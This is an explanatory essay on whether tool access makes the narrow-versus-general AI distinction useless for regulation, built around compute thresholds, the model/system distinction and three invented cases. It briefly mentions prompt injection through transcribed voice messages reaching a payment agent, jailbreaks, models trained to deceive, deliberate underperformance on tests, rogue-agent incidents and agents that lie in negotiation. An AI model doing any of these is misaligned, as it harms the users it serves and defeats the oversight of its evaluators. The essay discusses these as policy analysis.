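# Does tool access make the distinction between narrow and general AI useless for regulation?

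## What narrow, general, model, system and tool mean in AI regulation

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide which products get the strictest rules. The European Union's AI Act mostly goes by what an AI system does and what it is for. It bans some practices outright, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. But the Act also has separate rules for the AI model, the trained network at the core of a product such as ChatGPT, if that model can do many different tasks. Several US state laws are also based on the model. Under these model-based rules, who faces the stricter duties depends largely on how much computing went into training. The EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the state laws usually start at 10^26.

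Hardly anyone uses a model on its own, though. Developers connect models to web browsers, programs that run code, email accounts, payment services and sometimes other models. When a firm gives someone else's model access to payments, the model's training doesn't change, so its legal class may stay the same while the damage it could do increases. Critics of the model-based approach conclude that it misses the risk, and some want rules for whole systems, uses or companies instead. Its defenders answer that the dangerous abilities still come from the model, and that a model's training is easier to check than everything users later connect to it.

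Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how far tools extend what a model can do. Some of it arises because people use certain words, especially "general", in two or three senses.

### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI works in one limited domain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives chess as an example of a narrow domain and classes self-driving cars as narrow systems. It puts artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, at the other end of the range. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have long fallen in between. *Narrow AI*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, treats the distinction as a matter of degree because text, though a very large domain, is still a domain.

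The usual legal category is general-purpose AI, which has a much lower threshold than artificial general intelligence. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey backed by 29 national governments, the term covers models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks and do not specialise in one function. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, quote the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". Neither definition specifies how wide the range of tasks must be, and some borderline classifications are a little strange. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to related problems in biology. A self-driving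 car, which has to see, predict and steer, still counts as narrow.

"General" can mean three things here. The AI Act's wording refers to competence, the range of tasks a model or system performs well. People also call a technology general when it has many possible uses, even if it has only one skill. For example, a hospital, a farm and a customs office could all use a program that recognises objects in photographs. The third meaning is reach, the range of things in the world that a system can read, change or set off. A twenty-line script that holds a company's banking password has considerable reach but almost no competence. A highly competent model on an isolated computer has little reach, because it can affect the world only through the person reading its answers.

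Tools plainly add reach. They can add competence too, since a model that can run code no longer has to do long division in its head, so to speak, and they open up new uses along the way. The critics' complaint, put in these terms, is that the rules for models follow competence when much of the danger now comes from reach. That complaint has force, but reach does not replace competence. Stealing money through a payment account takes some skill at deception or at breaking into things, and a system without that skill can mostly do harm by accident. (Accidents can be expensive, of course.)

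### What happens when a model uses a tool

Some laws depend on the distinction between a model and a system, but that distinction is not well settled. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, about half as many of "AI model", and frequent confusion about the boundary between the two. They propose definitions for today's neural networks that are simple enough to apply. A model consists of its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its architecture, which specifies the calculations that use those numbers. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside, and any configuration and extra components that connect them.

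Under this definition, the model does not include the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, or a database from which the system fetches documents. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, changes the model itself. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

To see where tools belong, it helps to follow a single request. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, has a user ask about the weather in Paris:

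1. The application sends the model the user's question, along with a list of the tools available. Here there is one, a weather lookup that takes a location as its input.
2. The model outputs a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text containing the name of the tool and the location "Paris".
3. The application reads that text and runs the lookup.
4. The application sends the result, 25 degrees, back to the model together with the question and the tool call.
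5. The model outputs a sentence for the user, or else another tool call, in which case the process repeats from the third step.

The model never contacts the weather service itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." It produces a request, which somebody's software may or may not carry out.

If the weather lookup is replaced with a tool that issues refunds, another of OpenAI's examples, the five steps and the model stay the same, but the third step now moves money. The whole difference in what the system can do comes from the application developer's code and its permissions. Sun and colleagues draw the same conclusion in general terms: "The capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model." They were correcting the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many regulators borrow,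 which in 2022 described models as interacting with their environments.

A tool is software or a service that a model can call. The scaffold is the program that runs the model in a loop, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) says that it "mediates between the LLM [large language model] and the external environment". Some publications, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count tools as part of the scaffolding. For regulation it is better to keep the two separate, because one firm may write the scaffold while another runs a tool, such as a payment service.

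An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. They consider tool calling the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. EU law does not define "AI agent", according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, but an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system.

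In practice, the division between a model that writes and a system that acts is not clean. The model's developer sometimes runs the tools as well. For example, Anthropic executes web searches and code on its own servers, and one customer request can set off several searches before an answer comes back. Skill at using tools also comes partly from training. Anthropic optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools for editing files, running commands and controlling a browser, and Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Some of the ability to use a browser well is therefore in the model's parameters, even though the browser is outside the model. This means a regulator who looks only at models is still looking at part of what tools add.

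### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store decimals.

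Developers do not always publish the total, so outsiders estimate it, either from the chips and the length of the training run or from the size of the model and its data. For language models the second method has a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Developers split training text into tokens, which are fragments of words. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 9.5 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (9.5 × 10^12), or roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference compute, the computing used to run the finished model for its users, is a separate quantity.

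Lawmakers use training compute as a trigger because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Regulators can also verify it, and developers can estimate it before training begins, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

### Three cases

Three invented cases make it easier to compare the rules.

Case A is a text model that its developer trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A second firm, which had no part in the training, connects the model to a browser, an email account, a payment service and a code interpreter (a tool that runs programs the model writes).

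Case B is a model whose developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times as much. The developer also connects it to the same four kinds of tool.

Case C is a model that only transcribes speech, and it is used only as a tool for A. When a voice message arrives, A's scaffold sends the recording to C and passes the transcript back to A.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and marks the estimate as low-precision. A took about a fifth as much as GPT-4, and B took nearly ten times as much as GPT-4. A is therefore below both the EU and the US thresholds, and B is above both. A is still capable, because training methods have improved and a developer can now get much more out of the same number of operations than OpenAI could when it built GPT-4.

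A and B have the same reach, and B is presumably more competent. People who think danger depends on reach will want similar rules for both, while those who think it depends on competence will worry mainly about B. A and B also differ in who connects the model to its tools, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. B's developer controls the training, the scaffold and the permissions, whereas the developer of the model in A may not know that its product can now spend money.

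C is included because a tool can itself be a model. C's competence is as narrow as a chess program's, but it passes whatever a caller says in a voice message to A, including any fraudster's instructions, and A can make payments. The European Commission's guidance generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. A large transcription model might well meet both criteria, but the law firm Freshfields notes that the guidance excludes models limited to narrow tasks and gives speech transcription as one example.

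### What a classification has to do to be useful

Calling the distinction between narrow and general AI useless is a strong claim, because a legal category can miss some cases, catch some harmless ones and still be useful. Whether this one is useful depends on what regulators need from it, and they can reasonably ask three things of it.

A strict regulatory tier fails if it leaves out most of the dangerous systems or takes in many harmless ones. Compute is at a disadvantage as a criterion because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that stacked proxies tend to drift away from their purpose, and cites as a precedent the US export controls of the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration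 had to revise it repeatedly. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years.

A company and its regulator also need to be able to tell which class a product belongs to before it hurts anyone. Sun and colleagues ask that each element of a legal definition correspond to something officials can observe or document. Without that, some firms follow rules they don't need to, and others unknowingly break rules that apply to them.

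These two demands conflict. Classifying by risk would best meet the first, but nobody has a good way to measure risk. Capability is easier to measure, though still difficult, and can generally be measured only after training. Compute is the easiest to check but the least closely related to what regulators care about. Tools make the conflict worse because the second firm in case A can add a new one at any time, including long after any check.

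Finally, a classification has to place duties on someone able to act. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on another company's model gives EU regulators both a model and a system to regulate, and often two companies with different obligations. Courts and regulators have already had to choose between the model and the system. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added drew out the behaviour. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it at the time. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures for users, which changed the system, but any personal data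 already in the model from training may well have stayed there.

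## The case for regulating systems, uses or companies instead of models

The critics of model-based rules agree that training compute is the wrong basis for regulation, but they disagree about what should replace it. Some want to regulate systems and how people use them, while others want to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI. Both groups could cite the payment agent in case A, which can empty a bank account although its model is below the EU and US thresholds. However, a law about large companies might not cover that agent either.

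### An email that looks like any other

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, begin with phishing. Suppose a fraudster asks a language model to write to an employee about an urgent project deadline and tell her to open the attachment. Nothing in the email is malicious, and honest project managers send ones like it every day. The harmful part is the attachment, which the fraudster has no reason to show the model. From cases like this Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton University, build a general argument about misuse:

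1. Whether an output does harm depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The person misusing a model decides what the model gets to see, and can leave out whatever would reveal the purpose.
3. The model therefore can't tell the fraudster's request from one by the marketing department.
4. A developer who trains the model to refuse the fraudster has to make it refuse the marketing department too.
5. So the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Against phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

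The argument holds even if developers learn to prevent jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, because the fraudster in the example never needs one. Similarly, a model that refused to write anything false could still aid disinformation by accurately summarising news stories for someone who then adds a misleading frame. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

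They make the claim mainly about misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. At first they counted intimate images made without consent as another exception. A reader then pointed out that the model can't know whether the person shown has consented, so this is really the phishing email again, and they corrected the essay. (Many developers block all nudity anyway, which costs them much less than blocking all email would.)

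The essay is mostly about models that write text for people, and tools complicate its argument. An agent that builds the fake login page, writes the email and sends it handles every step of the fraud, so it has the context that the argument assumes is missing. A careful fraudster could still split the job between several conversations or models. But tools also strengthen the essay's conclusion, because so much now depends on permissions that the model's developer may know nothing about, as in case A.

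Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to think that nobody can certify a model as safe without knowing where it will run. But a law can put some models in a stricter tier without certifying any of them as safe. It only has to pick out the models that could do the most damage in the wrong setting. Narayanan and Kapoor dislike the thresholds, and say policymakers chose 10^26 "rather arbitrarily", but one of their own recommendations needs a similar selection, because somebody has to decide which models deserve the effort. It concerns red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. They want testers to stop asking whether a model can be misused, since the answer is always yes, and instead find out what the newest models allow attackers to do, such as automating a whole hack from the first scan of a victim's social media to hiding the traces.

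### Agents and the AI Act's categories

The European version of the argument comes from law rather than computer science. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) judge the AI Act by the principle, long professed by EU lawmakers, that a law should describe what a technology does or the intended result, and leave the technique open. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members are regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run platforms that host other firms' models, were among the members that supported or contributed to the project, though CERRE says they are not responsible for the content.

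Their cautionary example is the EU's 2002 definition of an electronic communications service as one that mainly conveys signals over a network. The definition seemed neutral at the time. By their account, internet calling later fell outside it, although it often did the same job as a telephone line, and so escaped some of the telephone companies' duties. The companies complained until the EU rewrote the definition.

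Meyers and colleagues think the AI Act's definition of an AI system passes the test, because it describes functions and would cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. They think the compute thresholds, which lawmakers added after ChatGPT appeared, fail it. As with any proxy, companies and officials spend their time working out whether a model has crossed the threshold instead of whether it is dangerous, and some companies will arrange things to stay below it. The thresholds can also miss risky small models. In distillation, for example, developers use a large model to train a smaller one that gives comparable results with a fraction of the resources. The small model may inherit the large one's risks and still fall below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's guidance treats the two as one model if the same provider made both, but not if a different company did the distilling. Two equally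 dangerous small models could therefore end up in different legal classes because of who made them.

As an alternative, they suggest counting users, because the number is easier to measure, harder to manipulate, and reflects the idea that risk grows with the number of people exposed. This works well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice but badly for a model connected to tools, since one finance department with one payment agent can lose a great deal of money, and a criminal can do harm as the only user. The number of users is also unknown before release. They call the measure imperfect, and their stronger point is about agents.

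Since an agent counts as a system, the Act's duties for model providers don't apply to it as such. The Act's list of high-risk systems doesn't suit it either, because it is designed for systems with a fairly stable purpose. A general office agent might rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use, and then book train tickets. If its provider follows the strictest rules at all times, the high-risk requirements also apply to booking train tickets. If regulators treat the agent more like a general-purpose model, they have no way to single out the worrying agents, because training compute, the authors write, "would not meaningfully capture whether an agent entails systemic risks".

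Some of the Act's requirements also assume that a task has a right answer. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate, which a company can measure for a system that reads X-rays. Meyers and colleagues ask what accuracy would mean for an agent that negotiates on someone's behalf and could get a better deal by lying. They expect much of an agent's risk to come from the deployer, the organisation that uses it and sets its goals, surroundings and permissions, but the Act puts most of the burden on the provider.

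Their remedy is "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law shouldn't favour one way of dividing the work between companies. The Act assumes that a model provider supplies a system provider, which supplies a deployer. In practice, software may put together a chain of services for a single request and drop it a moment later. Under this proposal, one company would still have the main responsibility before release, so that several don't duplicate the same compliance work. After release, every company in the chain would share whatever the others need to trace a fault and fix it.

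Under the Act, a provider whose general-purpose model is below the systemic-risk threshold currently has no specific duty to report serious incidents, and the provider and the firms building on its model don't have to warn one another. If the agent in case A began paying fraudsters because of a weakness in its model, a dozen other firms could keep using the model without hearing about the problem. Stricter rules for models above 10^25 FLOP would not close this gap.

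Meyers and colleagues, however, recommend a cautious approach. They want the Commission's AI Office to watch first how well contracts, market incentives and the existing duties control the risks of general-purpose systems, and to write detailed guidance later, once good practice and market failures are visible. This is sensible advice for a young technology if the early failures are small.

### Who checks the systems, and when

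Regulating systems instead of frontier models extends the rules from a handful of developers to everyone who builds on their work, and no agency could inspect all of those systems before release. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. It also notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. These figures are old, and they leave out most of the systems that firms assemble from an unmodified model and a few tools.

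Narayanan and Kapoor would make whoever hosts a model watch for misuse and report it, rather than ask anyone to check millions of AI systems. A host can have human analysts look back over the hundreds of requests one account has made, which reveals far more than a single request for an email. The other defences would go at points that attacks have to pass through. A bank, for example, can screen transfers for fraud without knowing which model, if any, ordered them. There are many fewer of these points than there are AI systems, so the question of who would check every system is a less serious objection than it sounds.

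Monitoring on this scale costs money, however. Tech Policy Press reports in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which screen a model's outputs for policy violations, can add more than 20% to the cost of running it. People then have to review what the software flags. Cybersecurity analysts already get thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. Hosting duties also don't stop a criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer, because no one else is hosting it.

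Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026), published two years after their first essay, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify restricting what companies may release. They write that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain a few months at most. They would rather put the effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. For instance, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA more strictly, which helps whether or not the customer used AI. They also point to software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed unaided humans for years and has been free for anyone to use, and defenders have made it a standard part of their work.

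They acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the change won't be smooth. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and they don't think the US federal government is good at any of these. Their answer to "who checks, and when" is that many institutions check all the time, but this depends on governments organising it.

Until then the few months matter, and Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this. They say that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. But someone has to choose which releases to test or delay, and that means classifying models by compute or some better measure.

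### Regulating the company

The other camp thinks that rules about uses are worse than the problem they solve. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things like jobs, loans and healthcare. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a firm advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Small businesses would have been exempt as users, but many ordinary companies would not.

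This shows only that a legislature can draft a use-based law badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan also have a stronger objection. Some of the dangers that worry them most, such as a tendency to deceive, arise while a developer is training a model. Under a law that applies only at the point of use, the model's users would have to manage a risk that they can't detect and that may harm them first. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing argument barely addresses this, because they assume that the human is the one with bad intentions.

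Rules for models do cover training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think they have become outdated quickly. Their evidence comes from September 2024, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Many people had expected OpenAI's next frontier model to be much larger. Instead the company released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, which clearly beat other frontier models at mathematics and programming. It does better when given more inference compute to think with. OpenAI also released a far smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in those two subjects and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Within months another small model, o3-mini, had caught up with the full-size o1 in both.

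The argument about scaffolding is similar, since part of what a powerful system can do comes from how it combines models with other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a developer that runs dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, each on a piece of one task. A training threshold applies to each model separately, so the whole group could count as less dangerous than one big model. They also imagine a company with two models, a highly capable agent with no special knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model trained on dangerous unpublished data. The serious risk comes from connecting them, as happens when one model becomes another's tool.

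Even counting the training compute is getting harder. Regulators have to decide whether to include the computing a developer spent on generating artificial training data or on failed training runs, and whether running a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release. States could decide differently, so a model covered in one could be exempt in another.

These points count against using training compute as the measure, but they support regulating systems just as much as regulating companies. The case for companies needs a further argument, which Ball and Ramakrishnan base on a comparison of banks with drug makers. A pill that has left the factory doesn't normally become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail. That is one reason US law regulates banks as institutions.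 Ball and Ramakrishnan consider AI developers more like banks, because the companies constantly change their products and have to keep monitoring them. Some of the risks also don't involve a model's properties, such as a spy stealing a valuable algorithm or a developer quietly abolishing the internal body meant to prevent such things.

Their sample law therefore applies to any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on compute. It could also use a hybrid rule that regulates everything a company does if it has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations.

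The paper deliberately leaves open which duties would follow, partly because its authors may disagree about them. A light version would have companies disclose how they train and test their systems, how they supervise risky internal uses and whether dangerous abilities have appeared. A more demanding one would add written risk procedures, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest option it mentions is the regime for nuclear power stations, with licences and constant inspection. The paper endorses none of these in particular, though it treats some meaningful transparency requirements as justified.

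For tools, the most useful part of the proposal is how it handles change. A model-based law usually requires disclosures when a developer releases a new model, so it has to define "new" and settle whether an existing model with a browser attached counts. A company-based law wouldn't have to settle this. A covered company would report at regular intervals on major new abilities in any of its models or systems. Between those reports, it would disclose any big decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expressly include integrating an existing model into a new system. The developer in case B, if it spends enough to be covered, would have to report connecting its model to payments whenever that made a large enough difference to capability or risk.

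The approach also solves part of the problem in case A. If a company that spends billions trained A's small model, the rules cover the company and its work on the model, regardless of how much compute the model used. They would have covered o1-mini this way. The second firm, which supplied the tools, would still not be covered.

A company could try to get around the law by dividing its research budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks in fields such as banking and bankruptcy, and that an attempt would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading companies. That seems right, but small firms are a bigger problem for them.

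### The small firm with a downloaded model

Suppose the second firm in case A uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The firm runs it on rented computers and writes its own scaffold, so no model provider can monitor the firm or cut off its access. The firm has only a few employees and will never spend a billion dollars on research, so it has no duties under the Carnegie proposal.

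Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the general form of this objection themselves. Dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, and a law for the largest developers would then be too narrow. They reply that the law would still be necessary, because the most advanced companies would go on creating risks that nobody else does. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for what lies behind the frontier. They consider a separate law for companies further back, which would work only while those companies were few. They also consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might fail without considerable international cooperation. They most clearly support a large investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which is very close to what Kapoor and Narayanan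 propose.

Cheaper development would make the gap larger. Meyers and colleagues mention DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that achieved very high performance quickly and at relatively low cost, partly by building on other companies' work. A threshold in dollars misses a developer that spends little, much as one in FLOP misses an efficient model. Ball and Ramakrishnan still expect their threshold to need fewer updates, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

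How much the omission matters depends on the harm. Fraud is illegal whatever software the fraudster uses, and a firm that carelessly lets its agent lose customers' money can expect lawsuits. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that many foreseeable misuses are already crimes. Small firms are a hard case mainly where the damage would be so great that punishing them afterwards would be no use.

There is little public evidence on how often firms of this kind cause serious harm. In March 2025 Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases, and suggested that harm may be difficult to trace to a particular modification. *The Factory Gate Fallacy*, a 2026 forum post, argues against the belief that the danger and the people who understand it are at a few leading laboratories. It cites incidents with rogue agents from the first five months of 2026, documented by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience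 and the evaluation organisation METR, some of which affected real people and infrastructure. These incidents show that things go wrong after a model leaves its developer, but not that small firms with downloaded models are to blame. Some of the post's other evidence is confidential, so outsiders can't check it.

Williams and colleagues come closest to a rule for the small firm. They count scaffolding as a modification, so they class anyone who builds a scaffold around another company's model as a downstream developer. They would start with duties for the original developer, which could add safeguards and restrict what customers may change. This works when customers use the model through the developer's servers, but once a firm has downloaded the parameters, the original developer has few ways to enforce these measures. For such cases, they would have governments keep watch and be ready to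 impose targeted duties on downstream developers that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Those developers might have to test a modified model for new dangerous abilities and report incidents.

A firm that has a model's parameters is better placed to examine the model than one that only sends it requests, though a business of five people may lack the skill to do so. Officials would also have to find the few worrying firms among many thousands, which would require some idea of which models, with which tools, are worrying.

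### What the critics keep

None of this work shows that classifying models is useless, and most of it doesn't try to. Narayanan and Kapoor write that testing and aligning models has its uses, but that safety has to be much broader. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either don't help. Little in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay apart from its title seems to conflict with this. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who cite both essays, say their own argument holds even if O'Keefe is right.

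Meyers and colleagues accept that the EU threshold helped get the Act started, since officials could draw up a first list of models without long debates about criteria. They expect it to matter less as the AI Office gains experience. Because few companies make such models, the office should eventually be able to assess them more directly. Direct assessment would be a better way to classify models, but the Act would still be classifying models. This position is fairly close to that of the thresholds' defenders, such as Heim and Koessler (2024), who in *Training Compute Thresholds* use compute to pick out models for further scrutiny.

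Critics of regulating models also keep the distinction between narrow and general AI, sometimes in the details of their proposals. Ball and Ramakrishnan count spending towards their billion-dollar threshold only if it goes into models meant for "a wide range of intellectual tasks". A company that spent two billion dollars on software for reading X-rays would presumably not be covered, and they say explicitly that they set narrow systems aside. Meyers and colleagues want the EU to develop its neglected category of general-purpose AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the compute used in pre-training, the main and earliest phase of training, a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. Yet its own definition of frontier AI covers general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of capability. Each of these critics changes what "general"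 applies to or how to measure it.

Critics have a much stronger case that a model's class is an incomplete basis for regulation than that it is useless. A regulator can't tell from the class who gave the model a payment account, whether a hundred copies are working together, or whether the companies involved would warn each other about a fault. To show that the class is useless, critics would need evidence that it also says next to nothing about what the finished system can do. The case of o1-mini suggests this is true of training compute, but it involves a new training method and longer thinking rather than tools. For tools, the answer depends on how much they add to a model's abilities and whether they help a weak model enough for it to catch up with a strong one.

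## The case for keeping thresholds on models

Defenders of the thresholds don't expect tools to let a weak model catch up with a strong one. The model still has to choose the right tool, give it the right input and combine the results, which is much of the difficulty. Suppose the firm in case A tells its agent to pay this month's invoices. The agent has to find them among hundreds of emails, notice that one supplier has billed twice, and judge whether a message about a new account number is genuine. The payment service can't do any of these things. Most calls by a much weaker model with the same four tools would fail, and a few would make wrong payments.

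Heim and Koessler, who set out the original defence of compute thresholds in 2024, argue more generally that improvements made after pre-training should leave the order of models much the same. Fine-tuning or better prompting, for instance, can improve a model considerably, but some of these improvements work better on larger models, so strong and weak models should both gain. Heim and Koessler think it unlikely that a model could catch up this way with one that took orders of magnitude more compute. If they are right, B, with fifty times the training compute of A, stays ahead as long as both have the same tools. Because this was a forecast, they sensibly suggest that a regulator could set the threshold about ten times lower than current models justify, to leave room for improvements that nobody has invented yet.

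### Few companies and early notice

Models like B are hard to make. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. A developer running these chips at 40% of peak speed would need about 29,000 of them for 100 days to perform 10^26 operations. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that this much computing would cost roughly $70 million, on optimistic assumptions and excluding salaries and failed experiments. Newer chips are faster, but training at this scale still takes deliberate planning.

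In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, each attempting a frontier training run once or twice a year. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. A government that waits until people are using a model may therefore have to look for it in many places.

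Developers also know the figure early, because they plan a run of this size in detail. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest a first notification once a company has allocated its chips, typically three to four weeks before training begins. Their update for the European Commission's research service, which Heim co-wrote, appears in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Officials can't learn much about the model's risks before it exists, but they can get their testers ready, and the company can protect the training run against theft. Belfield argues that waiting to see what a finished model can do is too risky, because by then someone may have stolen it or done harm with it.

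Companies report their own compute totals, so a threshold needs a check on cheating. Erben and colleagues propose that they report two estimates, one from each of the usual methods. Officials would then investigate any model that performs suspiciously well for the compute its developer declared. Cloud companies also have useful records, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows officials to demand them.

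### What a first filter has to do

A model above a compute threshold isn't necessarily dangerous. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and want regulators to use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The Institute for Law & AI takes the same position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

Other laws already use thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. A platform with 44 million users may be just as harmful, but the threshold determines which platforms must do the assessment.

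A developer whose AI model crosses the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities and assess the risks. The results would determine which safeguards the model needs. If the tests found nothing worrying, the developer could drop its interim precautions. Heim and Koessler's general rule is that a crude measure should trigger only cheap, provisional duties, while a more accurate one can justify expensive duties.

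They would also avoid basing most AI law on compute. Rules against discrimination in hiring should depend on how a system is used, copyright rules should cover all general-purpose models, and criminal law and liability should apply regardless of compute.

If the law classified models by what they can do, which would be more direct, a developer wouldn't know before training whether it applied. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that testers have no standard method, and that small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a score. A company could also train a model to do badly on a known test. Thorough testing is expensive, and a university laboratory might not be able to afford it. Somebody has to decide which models are worth the expense, and a compute threshold is a cheap way to do that.

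Using a compute threshold only as a filter to decide which models to test addresses the complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk. But missing a dangerous model is then a worse mistake than catching a harmless one, because the dangerous model may not be tested at all, while the harmless one wastes the developer's money on tests. The most serious objections are therefore about models below the threshold.

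### One developer behind many systems

If a dozen firms build payment agents on one model, a weakness in that model affects all of them. The developer can test for it once and retrain the model, but the firms can't retrain it unless they have its parameters, and even then each would repeat the same work.

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training, partly because companies fine-tune a model over and over, usually with about 1% of the compute that pre-training took. If every version needed a new measurement and new tests, many small firms would face a heavy burden for little gain. Heim and Koessler would instead have the developer test the original model thoroughly, with whatever enhancements bring out its abilities, and test again from time to time and whenever the changes amounted to a new family of models.

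This works less well for open-weight models. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, although controls on the hosting platform may survive. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a lower threshold for open-weight models, at least for some duties, because others can train them further and nobody can withdraw them. That threshold would have to be below 4 × 10^24 operations to cover the model in case A.

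### Cheaper training

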